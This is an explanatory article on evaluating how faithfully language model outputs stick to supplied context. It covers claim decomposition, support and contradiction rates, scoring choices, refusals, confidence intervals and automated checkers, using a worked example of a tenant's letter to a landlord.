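# Measuring whether language models stay grounded in the material they are given

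## What it means for an answer to be grounded in supplied material

People often give a language model material, such as notes or a medical record, and ask it to write a text from that material. The text is grounded to the extent that its content appears in the material or follows from it. Researchers also call this property faithfulness or attribution, and many call departures from the material hallucinations. The material supplied with the request is the context, whether the user pastes it in or a search step fetches it, while what the model learned in training is parametric knowledge. Measuring grounding means comparing the output with the context, and much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a match.

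Take a tenant who asks a model to write to the landlord about a broken heating system. The tenant supplies four facts: the heating has been off since 3 November, a three-month-old baby lives in the flat, the tenant wants the repair done by 14 November, and the flat is on the fourth floor. The first three are core facts, because a letter that lacks any of them fails its purpose. The floor is peripheral. The model writes:

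> The heating in my third-floor flat has been off since 3 November. A three-month-old baby lives here. I have already telephoned you twice. Please have the heating repaired by 14 November.

Now suppose the tenant supplies more. The long context has the same three core facts and twelve peripheral ones: the flat is on the fourth floor and has two bedrooms and five radiators; the tenancy began in March 2024; the rent is £950 a month, and the tenant pays it on the first; the boiler is in the kitchen cupboard; the building has a lift; a caretaker is there on weekdays; the tenant works from home on Fridays; the neighbour below has heating; and the landlord repainted the hallway in June. This time the model writes:

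> I have rented your two-bedroom flat on the fourth floor since March 2024 and pay the rent on the first of each month. The boiler is in the kitchen cupboard and is ten years old. I work from home on Fridays. The neighbour below has heating, but mine has been off since 3 November. Please have it repaired by 14 November.

A claim is one checkable statement from the output, and a supplied fact is one checkable statement from the context. In the first letter, the context supports the claims about the baby and the two dates but contradicts the claim that the flat is on the third floor. The claims about telephone calls in the first letter and the boiler's age in the second are unsupported, because the tenant's notes neither confirm nor contradict them. An omission is a supplied fact that the output neither states nor contradicts. The second letter omits the baby. It also omits the lift and the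 radiators, but leaving those out would not matter to a landlord.

### Grounding and truth

None of these labels depends on whether a statement is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed putting "according to the source" in front of a statement and asking whether the result is accurate. If the heating failed on 2 November and the tenant misremembered, "According to the tenant's notes, the heating has been off since 3 November" is still accurate, so the letter is grounded but wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures.

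Some tests use false sources deliberately. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gave models passages with fabricated evidence that wood is magnetic, then asked why a tree branch floats on water. The answer scored as correct is that wood is magnetic. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and answering "Paris" from that document counts as a hallucination, although Paris is correct. An obvious falsehood makes it easy to see whether the model followed the context or what it learned in training. A model that silently corrects a false source may also override an accurate one, such as a record newer than its training data.

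Conversely, an answer can be true but unsupported. If the first letter had mentioned "my two-bedroom flat", the words would have been true but unsupported by the short context, which doesn't mention bedrooms. The long context would have supported them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case from summaries of BBC articles. An article on the London mayoral election did not give the year, but a model's summary correctly added "2016", as did a journalist's summary. Maynez and colleagues saw no consensus among researchers on whether to allow such additions, but favoured allowing them when they are factual. In their results, more than 90% of the information that models added from outside the article was wrong, though this figure is little guide to how current models perform. A checker that has only the context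 still cannot tell whether an addition is true.

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to the context.

Researchers define the same terms differently, which makes the distinction harder to keep. Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic when the model misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic when it adds material from elsewhere. Bang and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and they count both of Maynez and colleagues' types as intrinsic. Recall tests, which ask for facts without supplying a source, measure what a model retained from training, not whether it stays grounded in supplied material.

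### Two directions of checking

A checker, which may be a person or a model, can work from the output to the source or from the source to the output. Going from output to source, the checker looks in the notes for each claim in the letter. This exposes the telephone calls and the wrong floor, but it cannot expose the baby's omission, because the second letter contains no claim about a baby. Going from source to output, the checker looks in the letter for each supplied fact. This exposes the baby's omission but not the telephone calls, since no supplied fact concerns them.

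A bad letter can easily pass either check alone. A letter that consists only of "The flat is on the fourth floor" passes the check from output to source, because the source supports its only claim. One that recites all fifteen facts and then invents ten grievances passes the check from source to output, because it includes every fact in the source.

Many evaluations nevertheless check mainly for what an answer adds to the source, not for what it leaves out. The faithfulness rubric in *HumaniBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, penalises any added detail, however plausible, but penalises an omission only where it misrepresents the source. That is a reasonable rule for judging accuracy. Under it, the second letter might not lose points for failing to mention the baby.

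The strict view, which requires both directions, comes from Lee, Joo and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*. Earlier work had usually accepted a response as grounded if it contained the right answer, or if some document in the context entailed it. Lee and colleagues instead required that the model use all the necessary knowledge in the context and stay within the limits of that knowledge. They split texts into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information: "Napoleon is a French general" becomes "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general". Let $C$ be the set of documents in the context, $C_G$ the necessary facts in them, $P$ the response and $P_A$ the facts in the response. The response is truly grounded when

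1. $\forall k \in C_G,\ k \in P$ (every necessary fact is in the response), and
2. $\forall k \in P_A,\ \exists c \in C$ such that $k \in c$ (every fact in the response is in some document of the context).

Lee and colleagues give the example of an application from a student named Gary, who has appeared in a magazine and has more than 100,000 followers on Instagram. One response leaves out the magazine, making him seem less accomplished. Another adds a YouTube channel, which the model inferred from its general knowledge of popular people on Instagram. The strict definition rejects both responses, although the older definitions accept them. When Lee and colleagues tested 25 models, all from 2023 or earlier, the models were consistently better at staying within the context than at using everything necessary in it.

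The first condition covers only necessary facts, so the second letter may leave out the lift but not the baby. Someone has to decide which facts are necessary, and that depends on the purpose of the text. The definition also doesn't account for emphasis, so a letter that first mentions the baby in its last line, after the rent and the radiators, meets both conditions.

*Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorts systems by how strictly they tie output to evidence. The loosest systems only make the evidence available to the model, while the strictest must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim. Strict systems are easier to audit, but they may answer less when the search fails or when the automatic check of whether the evidence supports a claim is unreliable.

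Passing both checks still does not prove that the model relied on the context, because it might have produced a supported statement from what it learned in training alone. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Altering the source helps to show whether the model used it. In the first version of their paper, from 2023, Lee and colleagues used a passage that dates the first iPhone's release to 2002. A model that answers "2007" has used what it learned in training.

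### Hard cases

Both conditions assume that a checker can decide whether a text contains a given fact. Paraphrase is the mildest difficulty. A checker that required identical wording would reject "we have had no heating since 3 November". It would also accept unsupported claims, since the words "3 November" from the tenant's notes would still match in a letter claiming that the tenant moved in that day. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) reports a "grounding rate" based on exact matches between a model's quoted evidence and the source, but cautions that a match shows where the words came from, not whether they support the conclusion.

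Most definitions therefore allow paraphrase but differ on inference. *RankJudge* (2026) tells the checker to accept reasonable inferences, including ones that combine several passages. *Averaging Bias* (2026) accepts only what the source supports directly or trivially entails, and tells the checker to reject doubtful cases. *GRACE* (2026) tests whether the conclusion is derivable from the passage alone. "The flat is cold" would probably pass under the *RankJudge* rule and might well fail under the *Averaging Bias* rule. Two grounding scores are hard to compare without knowing which rule each one used.

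Even correct arithmetic can depend on knowledge or assumptions that the supplied material doesn't state. From 3 to 14 November is eleven days, so "eleven days without heating by the deadline" follows from the notes if the heating stays off and the count doesn't include both end dates. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times refer to the theatrical editions.

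Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) study this dependence on outside knowledge in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They define their labels by what follows from the document alone and what follows only with external knowledge.

| Label | Condition | Example from a letter to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The document implies the sentence and has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it | "The heating has been off since 3 November." |
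| Implicitly supported | The document implies the sentence but lacks such an equivalent | "A child under one lives in the flat." |
| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | "The flat is on the third floor." |
| Fabricated | The sentence does not contradict the document, and neither the document nor external knowledge supports it | "I have telephoned you twice." |
| Out-dependent | The sentence follows only from the document together with external knowledge | "Babies lose heat faster than adults." |

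Ding and colleagues illustrate the out-dependent label with an article that credits Jack Nicklaus with six green jackets and a summary that says he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would recognize the summary as a paraphrase, but other readers would need to look it up. Of the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled, 61% were explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 12% fabricated and 9% out-dependent. On a strict reading, the out-dependent sentences are unsupported because the context does not establish them. If checkers can use common sense without a stated limit, they will count some of these sentences as supported, and different checkers will accept different ones.

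Dropping a hedge makes a text sound more certain without changing its topic. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that offered a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A model's paraphrase gave the disease as the explanation. Most of the five models tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. When rewriting scientific findings as news, two of the five changed the certainty of about three quarters of the sentences.

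Ding and colleagues instructed automatic checkers that a statement weaker than the source can still count as supported, while a stronger one counts as fabricated. This is logically sound, since "is" implies "may be" but not the reverse. However, it allows "the heating may be off", which would weaken the tenant's letter considerably. Belem and colleagues count both weakening and strengthening a claim as distortion, which seems the better rule for a text that someone will act on.

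The labels don't work for a source that contradicts itself. If one line of the notes dates the heating failure to 3 November and another to 5 November, the context both supports and contradicts each date. In classical logic a contradictory document implies every statement, and Ding and colleagues removed such documents from their data. Ming and colleagues kept them and required the model to answer that there is a conflict. One of their contexts, for example, gives two names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*, Richard Parker and William Shakespeare. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of language models, uses the same test and links it to legal practice, where lawyers need to know when documents conflict. The rule suits question answering, but a letter to a landlord has no natural place for a statement that the notes conflict, and the model would do better to ask the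 tenant which date is right.

### Kinds of support

Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, attribute the difficulty in these cases to the use of a yes-or-no label. They asked four commercial systems about a fictional company's quarterly revenue and gave them a report listing total revenue of $847.2 million. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with the words around it, one rounded it to "over $847 million", and one called it "revenue", implicitly assuming that the user meant total revenue. The report supports all four answers, but in different ways. A question such as "Is the company doing well?" requires more interpretation, because the model must first choose what counts as doing well.

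Sarkar and colleagues propose replacing the single label with a set of relations between a statement and its source, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on added assumptions. They argue that readers rarely check every claim, and that a reader who sees only "supported" can't tell which claims are inferences that take more thought to check than a quotation.

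The proposal is not yet a working scheme. The main obstacle, which Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge, is that almost any inference can be described as resting on an unstated premise, so the last category could include cases meant for the others. They count "an animal sat on the mat" as resting on the assumption that a cat is an animal. Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of word meanings as part of every document, so they would presumably call the same sentence supported outright.

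A yes-or-no label probably loses more information on some tasks than on others. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a five-level scale to catch claims that lose a qualifier or change direction between a web page and an answer. They scored 761,495 citations from ten models and found that most were either fully supported or fully fabricated, with few in between. In the summaries that Ding and colleagues labelled, by contrast, more than a fifth of the sentences were either implicitly supported or out-dependent. The tenant's letter is closer to the summaries, since the model is rewording material it already has.

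## Calculating support and contradiction rates

Once an evaluator has a rule for what counts as a match, they can calculate support and contradiction rates. They split the output into claims and the context into supplied facts, make each statement understandable on its own, and drop any that a checker cannot judge. They then collect a verdict on each remaining statement and divide the number of statements with a given verdict by the total number judged.

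Most versions of this procedure go back to the work of Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search engine PerplexityAI, for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the results against Wikipedia. One verdict per sentence would have been too coarse, because ChatGPT put an average of 4.4 pieces of information into a sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. Min and colleagues therefore split each biography into atomic facts. If $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in a response $y$, and $C$ is the source, the score of the response is

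$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

and the score of the model is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

The formula applies equally when $C$ is a tenant's notes instead of Wikipedia. It assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not conflict with itself. These assumptions may not hold for a letter based on a tenant's notes. People can disagree about whether the notes support a paraphrase or inference, facts about the baby matter more than facts about the lift, and the notes may contradict each other.

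### Preparing the statements

The letter that the model wrote from the short context yields ten claims if the evaluator splits it finely:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The heating in the tenant's flat is off. | Supported |
| The heating in the tenant's flat has been off since 3 November. | Supported |
| The tenant's flat is on the third floor. | Contradicted |
| A baby lives in the tenant's flat. | Supported |
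| The baby in the tenant's flat is three months old. | Supported |
| The tenant has telephoned the landlord. | Unsupported |
| The tenant has telephoned the landlord twice. | Unsupported |
| The tenant telephoned the landlord before writing this letter. | Unsupported |
| The tenant wants the landlord to have the heating repaired. | Supported |
| The tenant wants the repair done by 14 November. | Supported |

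The last two rows restate a request as a fact about what the tenant wants, because a request is neither true nor false. Every row also names its subject, because a checker reading "It has been off since 3 November" could not tell whether the heating, the boiler or the lift was off. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes how systems after FActScore dealt with this. SAFE replaces pronouns and vague references with names. VeriScore keeps details of time and place attached to each claim and extracts only verifiable claims.

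Models now do most of this splitting, and they can do it accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three claims. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a good splitter adds little error on ordinary prose.

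A poor splitter can distort the rates, because any claims it adds are counted against the model that wrote the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested one method, based on a grammatical parser, that turned a mention of "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". The paper recommends checking each claim against the sentence it came from and discarding any that the sentence does not support. This removed about 4 of the parser method's 33 claims per biography, but only 1.2 of the 43.5 from the paper's own method, which prompts a language model with hand-made examples.

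Repetition also distorts the count. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists uniqueness among its criteria for a good split, along with verifiability, coherence, clarity and completeness. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Ronaldo that names one club, Corinthians, and two trophies he won there. A splitter that attaches the club to each trophy counts the club twice, producing four units instead of three. If the source supported the club and only one of the trophies, the duplicate would raise the support rate from 67% to 75%.

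The choice of what to leave out of the count can affect the rates more than any of this. Min and colleagues told annotators to mark facts unrelated to the prompt as irrelevant and not to check them, but their published percentages show that these facts stayed in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%, and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to about 49%. In a letter based on notes, greetings and thanks can safely be left out because they assert nothing. A sentence such as "I am desperate" should be counted because it attributes a feeling to the tenant that isn't in the notes.

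The context also needs to be split, because models tend to find a smaller share of the facts in longer texts. In *ATOM*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) joined opening paragraphs of New York Times articles about COVID-19 into longer and longer texts and asked five models to list the facts in them. As the texts grew, the share of facts found fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been favoured because annotators had used it to draft the reference list. Even Claude Sonnet 4 found a smaller share in longer texts when it had to return each fact in a structured form with start and end dates. Keeping each passage under 400 tokens, roughly 300 English words, kept the share of facts found above 80%.

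All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an incomplete fact list biases the fact rates, probably upwards. Lairgi and colleagues attribute the losses to models favouring salient facts, and a model that writes a letter may well skip the same facts as a model that lists them. The fact support rate would then look high because the omitted facts are missing from the denominator. Cutting a long context into passages before listing its facts remedies this.

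Splitting a text into separate facts can also introduce errors. When Lairgi and colleagues split paragraphs into atomic facts before extracting structured facts, the share of reference facts found rose from 41% to 72%, but the share of extracted facts that were correct fell from 67% to 57%, partly because the model added facts it had inferred. Repeated runs also gave different results. Two runs on the same atomic facts shared only a little over half of their combined results, and two runs on the original paragraphs shared about a fifth. An evaluator should therefore make the list of supplied facts once, have a person correct it, and use it for every model and every letter.

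### Finer and coarser splitting

The support and contradiction rates for the tenant's first letter depend on the size of the unit. A coarser splitter would find five claims: the heating has been off since 3 November, the flat is on the third floor, a three-month-old baby lives there, the tenant has telephoned twice, and the tenant wants the repair by 14 November. An evaluator who judges whole sentences has only four units, and the first fails because it gives the wrong floor.

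| Unit | Number | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Larger claim | 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Smallest claim | 10 | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The contradiction rate for the same letter ranges from 10% to 25%, depending on how finely the letter is split into claims. Finer splitting gives the invented telephone calls more weight because they become three claims, while the wrong floor remains one.

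Liu and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the statement that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. The smaller unit "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the year and the exclusion, so a checker may compare it with the wrong figure. Keeping everything in one claim avoids this, but a wrong year then makes the whole claim fail. Their method stores the population as the main statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The checker sees all three together but scores each one separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three units fail.

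On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human verdicts, this method's scores differed from the human scores by an average of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. This improvement is small and matters less than the remaining error, which is a reason to be cautious about the score for any single biography.

Across many texts, it is hard to predict how the choice of splitter will affect the support rate. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same 6,000 biographies, written by 12 models. The coarsest splitter produced 20 claims per biography and the finest produced 44, yet both gave an average support rate of 33.0%. The other prompted splitters gave between 33.8% and 35.3%, and the parser-based one gave 24.1%. Rates for individual models varied more. GPT-4's, for example, ranged from 51.1% to 56.1% among the prompted splitters. With FActScore's splitter, the open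 model Alpaca 65B had a rate 3.3 points higher than InstructGPT's, but with the coarsest splitter InstructGPT's rate was slightly higher.

The right level of detail for splitting text into claims depends on the purpose. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites evidence that the best level depends on the checker that judges the claims. Two rates are comparable only if the same splitter produced the claims for both, and a small difference between models is worth checking with a second splitter.

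### The four rates

Let $A$ be the set of claims in an output $y$, and $F$ the set of supplied facts in the context $C$. The four rates are

$$\text{claim support rate} = \frac{|\{a \in A : C \text{ supports } a\}|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{claim contradiction rate} = \frac{|\{a \in A : C \text{ contradicts } a\}|}{|A|}$$

$$\text{fact support rate} = \frac{|\{f \in F : y \text{ states } f \text{ correctly}\}|}{|F|}$$

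$$\text{fact contradiction rate} = \frac{|\{f \in F : y \text{ contradicts } f\}|}{|F|}$$

Claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts count as unsupported, and source facts that the output neither states nor contradicts count as omitted. If an output states a fact correctly in one line and contradicts it in another, it is safer to count the fact as contradicted.

For the long context, take a fuller letter than the one quoted earlier, written from the same fifteen facts:

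> I have rented your two-bedroom flat on the fourth floor since March 2024. The rent is £950 a month, and I pay it on the first. The flat has six radiators, and the boiler, which is ten years old, is in the kitchen cupboard. A caretaker is in the building on weekdays, and I work from home on Fridays. You repainted the hallway in June. The neighbour below has heating, but mine has been off since 3 November. Please have it repaired by 14 November.

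This letter contains 20 claims when split about as finely as the first. The notes support 18 of them. They contradict the claim that the flat has six radiators, since it has five, and they don't give the boiler's age. The letter states twelve of the fifteen supplied facts correctly, contradicts one, and omits the baby and the lift.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Claim support rate | 6 of 10 = 60% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
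| Claim contradiction rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 1 of 20 = 5% |
| Fact support rate | 3 of 4 = 75% | 12 of 15 = 80% |
| Fact contradiction rate | 1 of 4 = 25% | 1 of 15 = 7% |

All four rates improve, but not all for the same reason. The number of unsupported claims fell from three to one. Each letter contains exactly one contradiction, so the contradiction rates fall only because the second letter has more claims and the second context has more facts. Anyone comparing contexts of different sizes should therefore report the counts beside the percentages. The rates also give equal weight to leaving out the baby and leaving out the lift.

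### Averaging over claims and over answers

A test usually covers many answers, and there are several ways to combine their results. Suppose the two letters above were the whole test. Pooling their claims gives 24 supported out of 30, or 80%. Averaging the two letters' rates gives 75%. If one contradicted or unsupported claim is enough to fail a letter, both letters fail and the score is 0%.

Pooling claims from all answers measures how often a claim in the output is supported, but it gives long answers more influence. Averaging over answers weights each request equally, which is usually closer to what a user cares about. FActScore and *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) both average over answers. *Trust Before Fusion* also gives half a point for a claim that the evidence partly supports. It scores individual claims because an answer scored as a whole can do well for being on topic even if it gets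 a year or place wrong.

Failing a whole answer for one unsupported claim is harsh, but it suits text that someone will send without checking. Min and colleagues objected that this rule gives the same score of zero to a biography with two thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth supported. *Averaging Bias* applies a similarly strict rule to individual summary sentences, counting a sentence as faithful only if the source supports every claim in it. The summary sentences contained 4.7 to 5.0 claims on average.

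The harsh rule also makes small error rates look large. If each claim has probability $p$ of being contradicted or unsupported, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with $n$ claims has at least one error is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each claim independently has a $p = 2\%$ chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 18% for 10 claims, 33% for 20, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100, so most long answers would contain an error.

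Errors are independent if an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Real errors tend to cluster: Min and colleagues found more of them in the later parts of biographies and suggested that early mistakes lead to later ones. If each answer has 20 claims and 2% of all claims are wrong, the share of answers that contain an error could be anywhere from 2%, if those answers are wrong throughout, to 40%, if no answer has more than one error. The formula assumes independence and gives 33%, which is near the top of that range, so an evaluator who has a verdict on each claim should count the answers with errors directly.

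### Why contradictions need their own rate

A single "not supported" label doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failed claim that the tenant needs to handle differently. The telephone calls aren't in the notes, but the tenant knows whether they took place and can keep or delete the sentence. The wrong floor contradicts the notes, and if the notes are right, it has to be removed.

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not-supported" facts and found that 43% were directly contradicted by a sentence in Wikipedia. Another 23% were claims that an article would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. The rest were mainly subjective statements and annotators' mistakes.

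Some scores keep the labels apart but then merge them into one number. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, designed such a score for reports that AI agents write about faults in computer systems. A judge model sorts claims into four groups: grounded ($G$), ungrounded ($U$), contradicted ($X$) and complementary ($K$). A complementary claim offers another perspective without conflicting with the rest, such as a second plausible cause of the fault. If $W$ is the total weight of the claims in a group, the score is

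$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + \rho\, W(X) + W(K)}$$

The weights depend on the type of evidence, with 1.0 for a claim that matches a tool's output and 0.6 for an inference. The parameter $\rho$ is the penalty for contradictions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5.

Kamelhar works through a report with two grounded claims (weights 1.0 and 0.95), one complementary (0.85), one ungrounded (0.6) and one contradicted (0.6). The score is 2.80 divided by 3.70, or 0.757. If the evidence had not addressed the contradicted claim, the denominator would have been 4.00 and the score 0.70. The report scores higher for contradicting its evidence than for going beyond it because, at the default setting, a contradicted claim adds only half its weight to the denominator. Even at $\rho = 1$, a contradiction lowers the score no more than an unsupported claim does. With equal weights, the first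 letter to the landlord scores 63%, although its claim support rate is 60%.

The penalty does serve a purpose, because setting it to zero has the same effect as removing contradicted claims from the count. In tests on 1,000 single claims from the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, doing so raised the average score by 0.045 to 0.058, depending on the judge. But the formula cannot make contradictions count for more than gaps.

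The complementary group is also a risk, because its claims add to the score without direct support. In a run on 200 FEVER claims with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, counting complementary claims as ungrounded cut the average score from 0.53 to 0.12. The judge had put 44% of the claims that FEVER marks as lacking enough evidence into that group, but in a later run on 1,000 claims it put only 2.6% of such claims there. Because the score depends so heavily on how the judge uses this one category, it is hard to interpret without the four counts behind it.

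Some verdicts fit neither label, and evaluators disagree about where to put them. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials by answering a standard set of questions about each trial report. For every answer, a search step fetched five passages from the report, and a GPT-5 judge chose among four verdicts: supported, contradicted, not found and out of scope. The conservative hallucination rate counts contradicted and not-found answers. The strict rate adds those that the judge called out of scope, so it is simply everything without support. These are the results for GPT-5's answers:

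| Topic | Supported | Conservative rate | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over topics | 64.3% | 34.8% | 35.7% |
| Adverse events | 50.0% | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Depressive symptoms | 61.6% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Distress or post-traumatic stress | 69.0% | 30.8% | 31.0% |

On average, the definitions differ by less than one percentage point. For adverse events they differ by nine, though only one trial covered that topic. Excluding the out-of-scope answers from the calculation would give a third figure for the same answers, 45%. The choice of definition matters more with a weaker judge. When Liang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, GPT-3.5 classified many more answers as out of scope, and the strict rate rose.

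Both definitions combine answers that the passages contradict with answers that the judge could not find in them. A rate of 35% could therefore mean that the model often misreported the trials, or that it drew reasonable conclusions that the five passages did not explicitly support. The second explanation must account for part of the rate, because support fell substantially on every topic when the judge saw only one passage. GPT-5 also agreed with the human reviewers on the direction of the overall risk in every trial, but the judge found support for only about 63% of those conclusions. A separate contradiction rate would have shown how many of the remaining 37% conflicted with the reports.

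### Refusals and very short answers

A model can raise its support rate by saying less. FActScore leaves out prompts that a model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of them, against 0.5% for InstructGPT. Counting every refusal as zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0% and InstructGPT's from 42.5% to 42.3%, reducing ChatGPT's lead from 15.8 points to 7.7.

The distortion is worst when a model declines the hard requests. ChatGPT's score in the same study fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so declining to write about obscure people would raise its average without making any biography more accurate. Suppose a model gets 95% of claims right on 50 easy requests and 55% on 50 hard ones, for an average of 75%. If it refuses 40 of the hard requests, its average on the remaining 60 requests rises to 88%.

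Counting refusals as zero is not always fair either, because refusing is the right response when the notes lack something essential. The practical solution is to report the response rate next to the support rate, and to compare two models on requests that both answered. Refusals also have to be removed before the responses are split. The biographies that Wanner and colleagues used included apologies for having no information about a person, and their splitters processed these like any other text.

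Very short answers cause the same problem without a refusal. The one-line letter "The flat is on the fourth floor" has a claim support rate of 100%. SAFE's solution, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is to set a target number of facts, $K$, and combine precision with recall. Precision $P$ is the claim support rate. Recall $R$ is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, with a maximum of 1, and the combined score is

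$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With $K = 10$, the one-line letter scores 18%, the letter from the short context 60% and the fuller letter from the long context 95%. Liu and colleagues note that the choice of $K$ is subjective. The score also counts all supported claims equally, whether they are about the radiators or the baby. An evaluator who has the context doesn't need $K$, because the supplied facts can serve as the target. Against the long context, the one-line letter has a fact support rate of 1 in 15, or 7%.

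An empty answer has no claims, so its claim support rate is zero divided by zero. Kamelhar assigns an empty report a neutral 0.5, which ranks it above any report with fewer than half of its claims supported. It is better to leave the rate undefined and count the answer as a non-response.

### Confidence intervals

A rate from a sample of letters needs an interval to show how much it might change with a different sample. The usual formula, which treats claims as independent, gives a standard error of $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$ for a support rate $\bar{s}$ over $n$ claims, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. But claims in the same letter share a context and a model's reading of it, so ten claims from one letter provide less information than ten claims from ten letters.

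Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, solved the same problem for benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. The solution is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for grouped data. Let $s_{i,c}$ be 1 if claim $i$ in answer $c$ is supported and 0 otherwise. Apart from a negligible correction in large samples, Miller's formula comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

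The inner sum adds the deviations within one answer. If they cancel out, the answer contributes little. If most of the answer's claims fail together, the sum and its square are large.

If 100 letters make 10 claims each, and 80 letters are fully supported while the other 20 have five unsupported claims each, the support rate is 90%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.95 points and a 95% interval from 88.1% to 91.9%. The clustered formula squares each letter's difference from the average of nine supported claims, so each fully supported letter adds $1^2$ and each of the others adds $(-4)^2$, for a total of 400. This gives a standard error of $\sqrt{400}/1000$, or 2 points, and an interval from 86.1% to 93.9%, about twice as wide. Miller found a larger gap on the reading benchmark DROP, where the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple one was 0.44.

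The cluster should be the largest group of claims that share something. If an evaluator generates five letters from each tenant's notes, all the claims from one tenant's five letters belong to one cluster. Other methods give similar results. *evalci* (2026), a software library, repeatedly redraws whole clusters at random and recalculates the rate each time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits a model in which every cluster has its own random shift up or down.

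Small tests are a problem for the clustered formula too. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. For claims within answers, the relevant count is the number of answers, so a test with 30 long letters can be small even if it contains 1,000 claims. These intervals also don't account for the choice of splitter or the checker's mistakes. The five-point range in GPT-4's rate that Wanner and colleagues found came from splitting identical texts in different ways.

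Comparing two models, or a short context with a long one, requires a confidence interval on the difference in rates. If the same tenants appear in both conditions, the evaluator should subtract one rate from the other for each tenant and compute the standard error of those differences. Some tenants' notes are harder to work from than others, and subtraction removes much of that variation. In one of Miller's examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores this way cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

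## How a checker reaches its verdict, and how often it is wrong

All four rates depend on verdicts, and most evaluators use automated checkers to produce them because human review is slow and expensive. The mistakes a checker typically makes depend on how it works.

### Natural language inference models

A natural language inference model compares two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs probabilities for entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (the premise rules the hypothesis out) and neutral (neither), which sum to one. To check a letter, an evaluator uses a sentence from the notes as the premise and a claim from the letter as the hypothesis. If the premise is "The flat is on the fourth floor", a good model assigns a high probability to contradiction for "The flat is on the third floor" and to neutral for "The tenant has telephoned the landlord".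 The evaluator repeats this with every sentence in the notes and usually keeps the highest entailment and contradiction probabilities for each claim.

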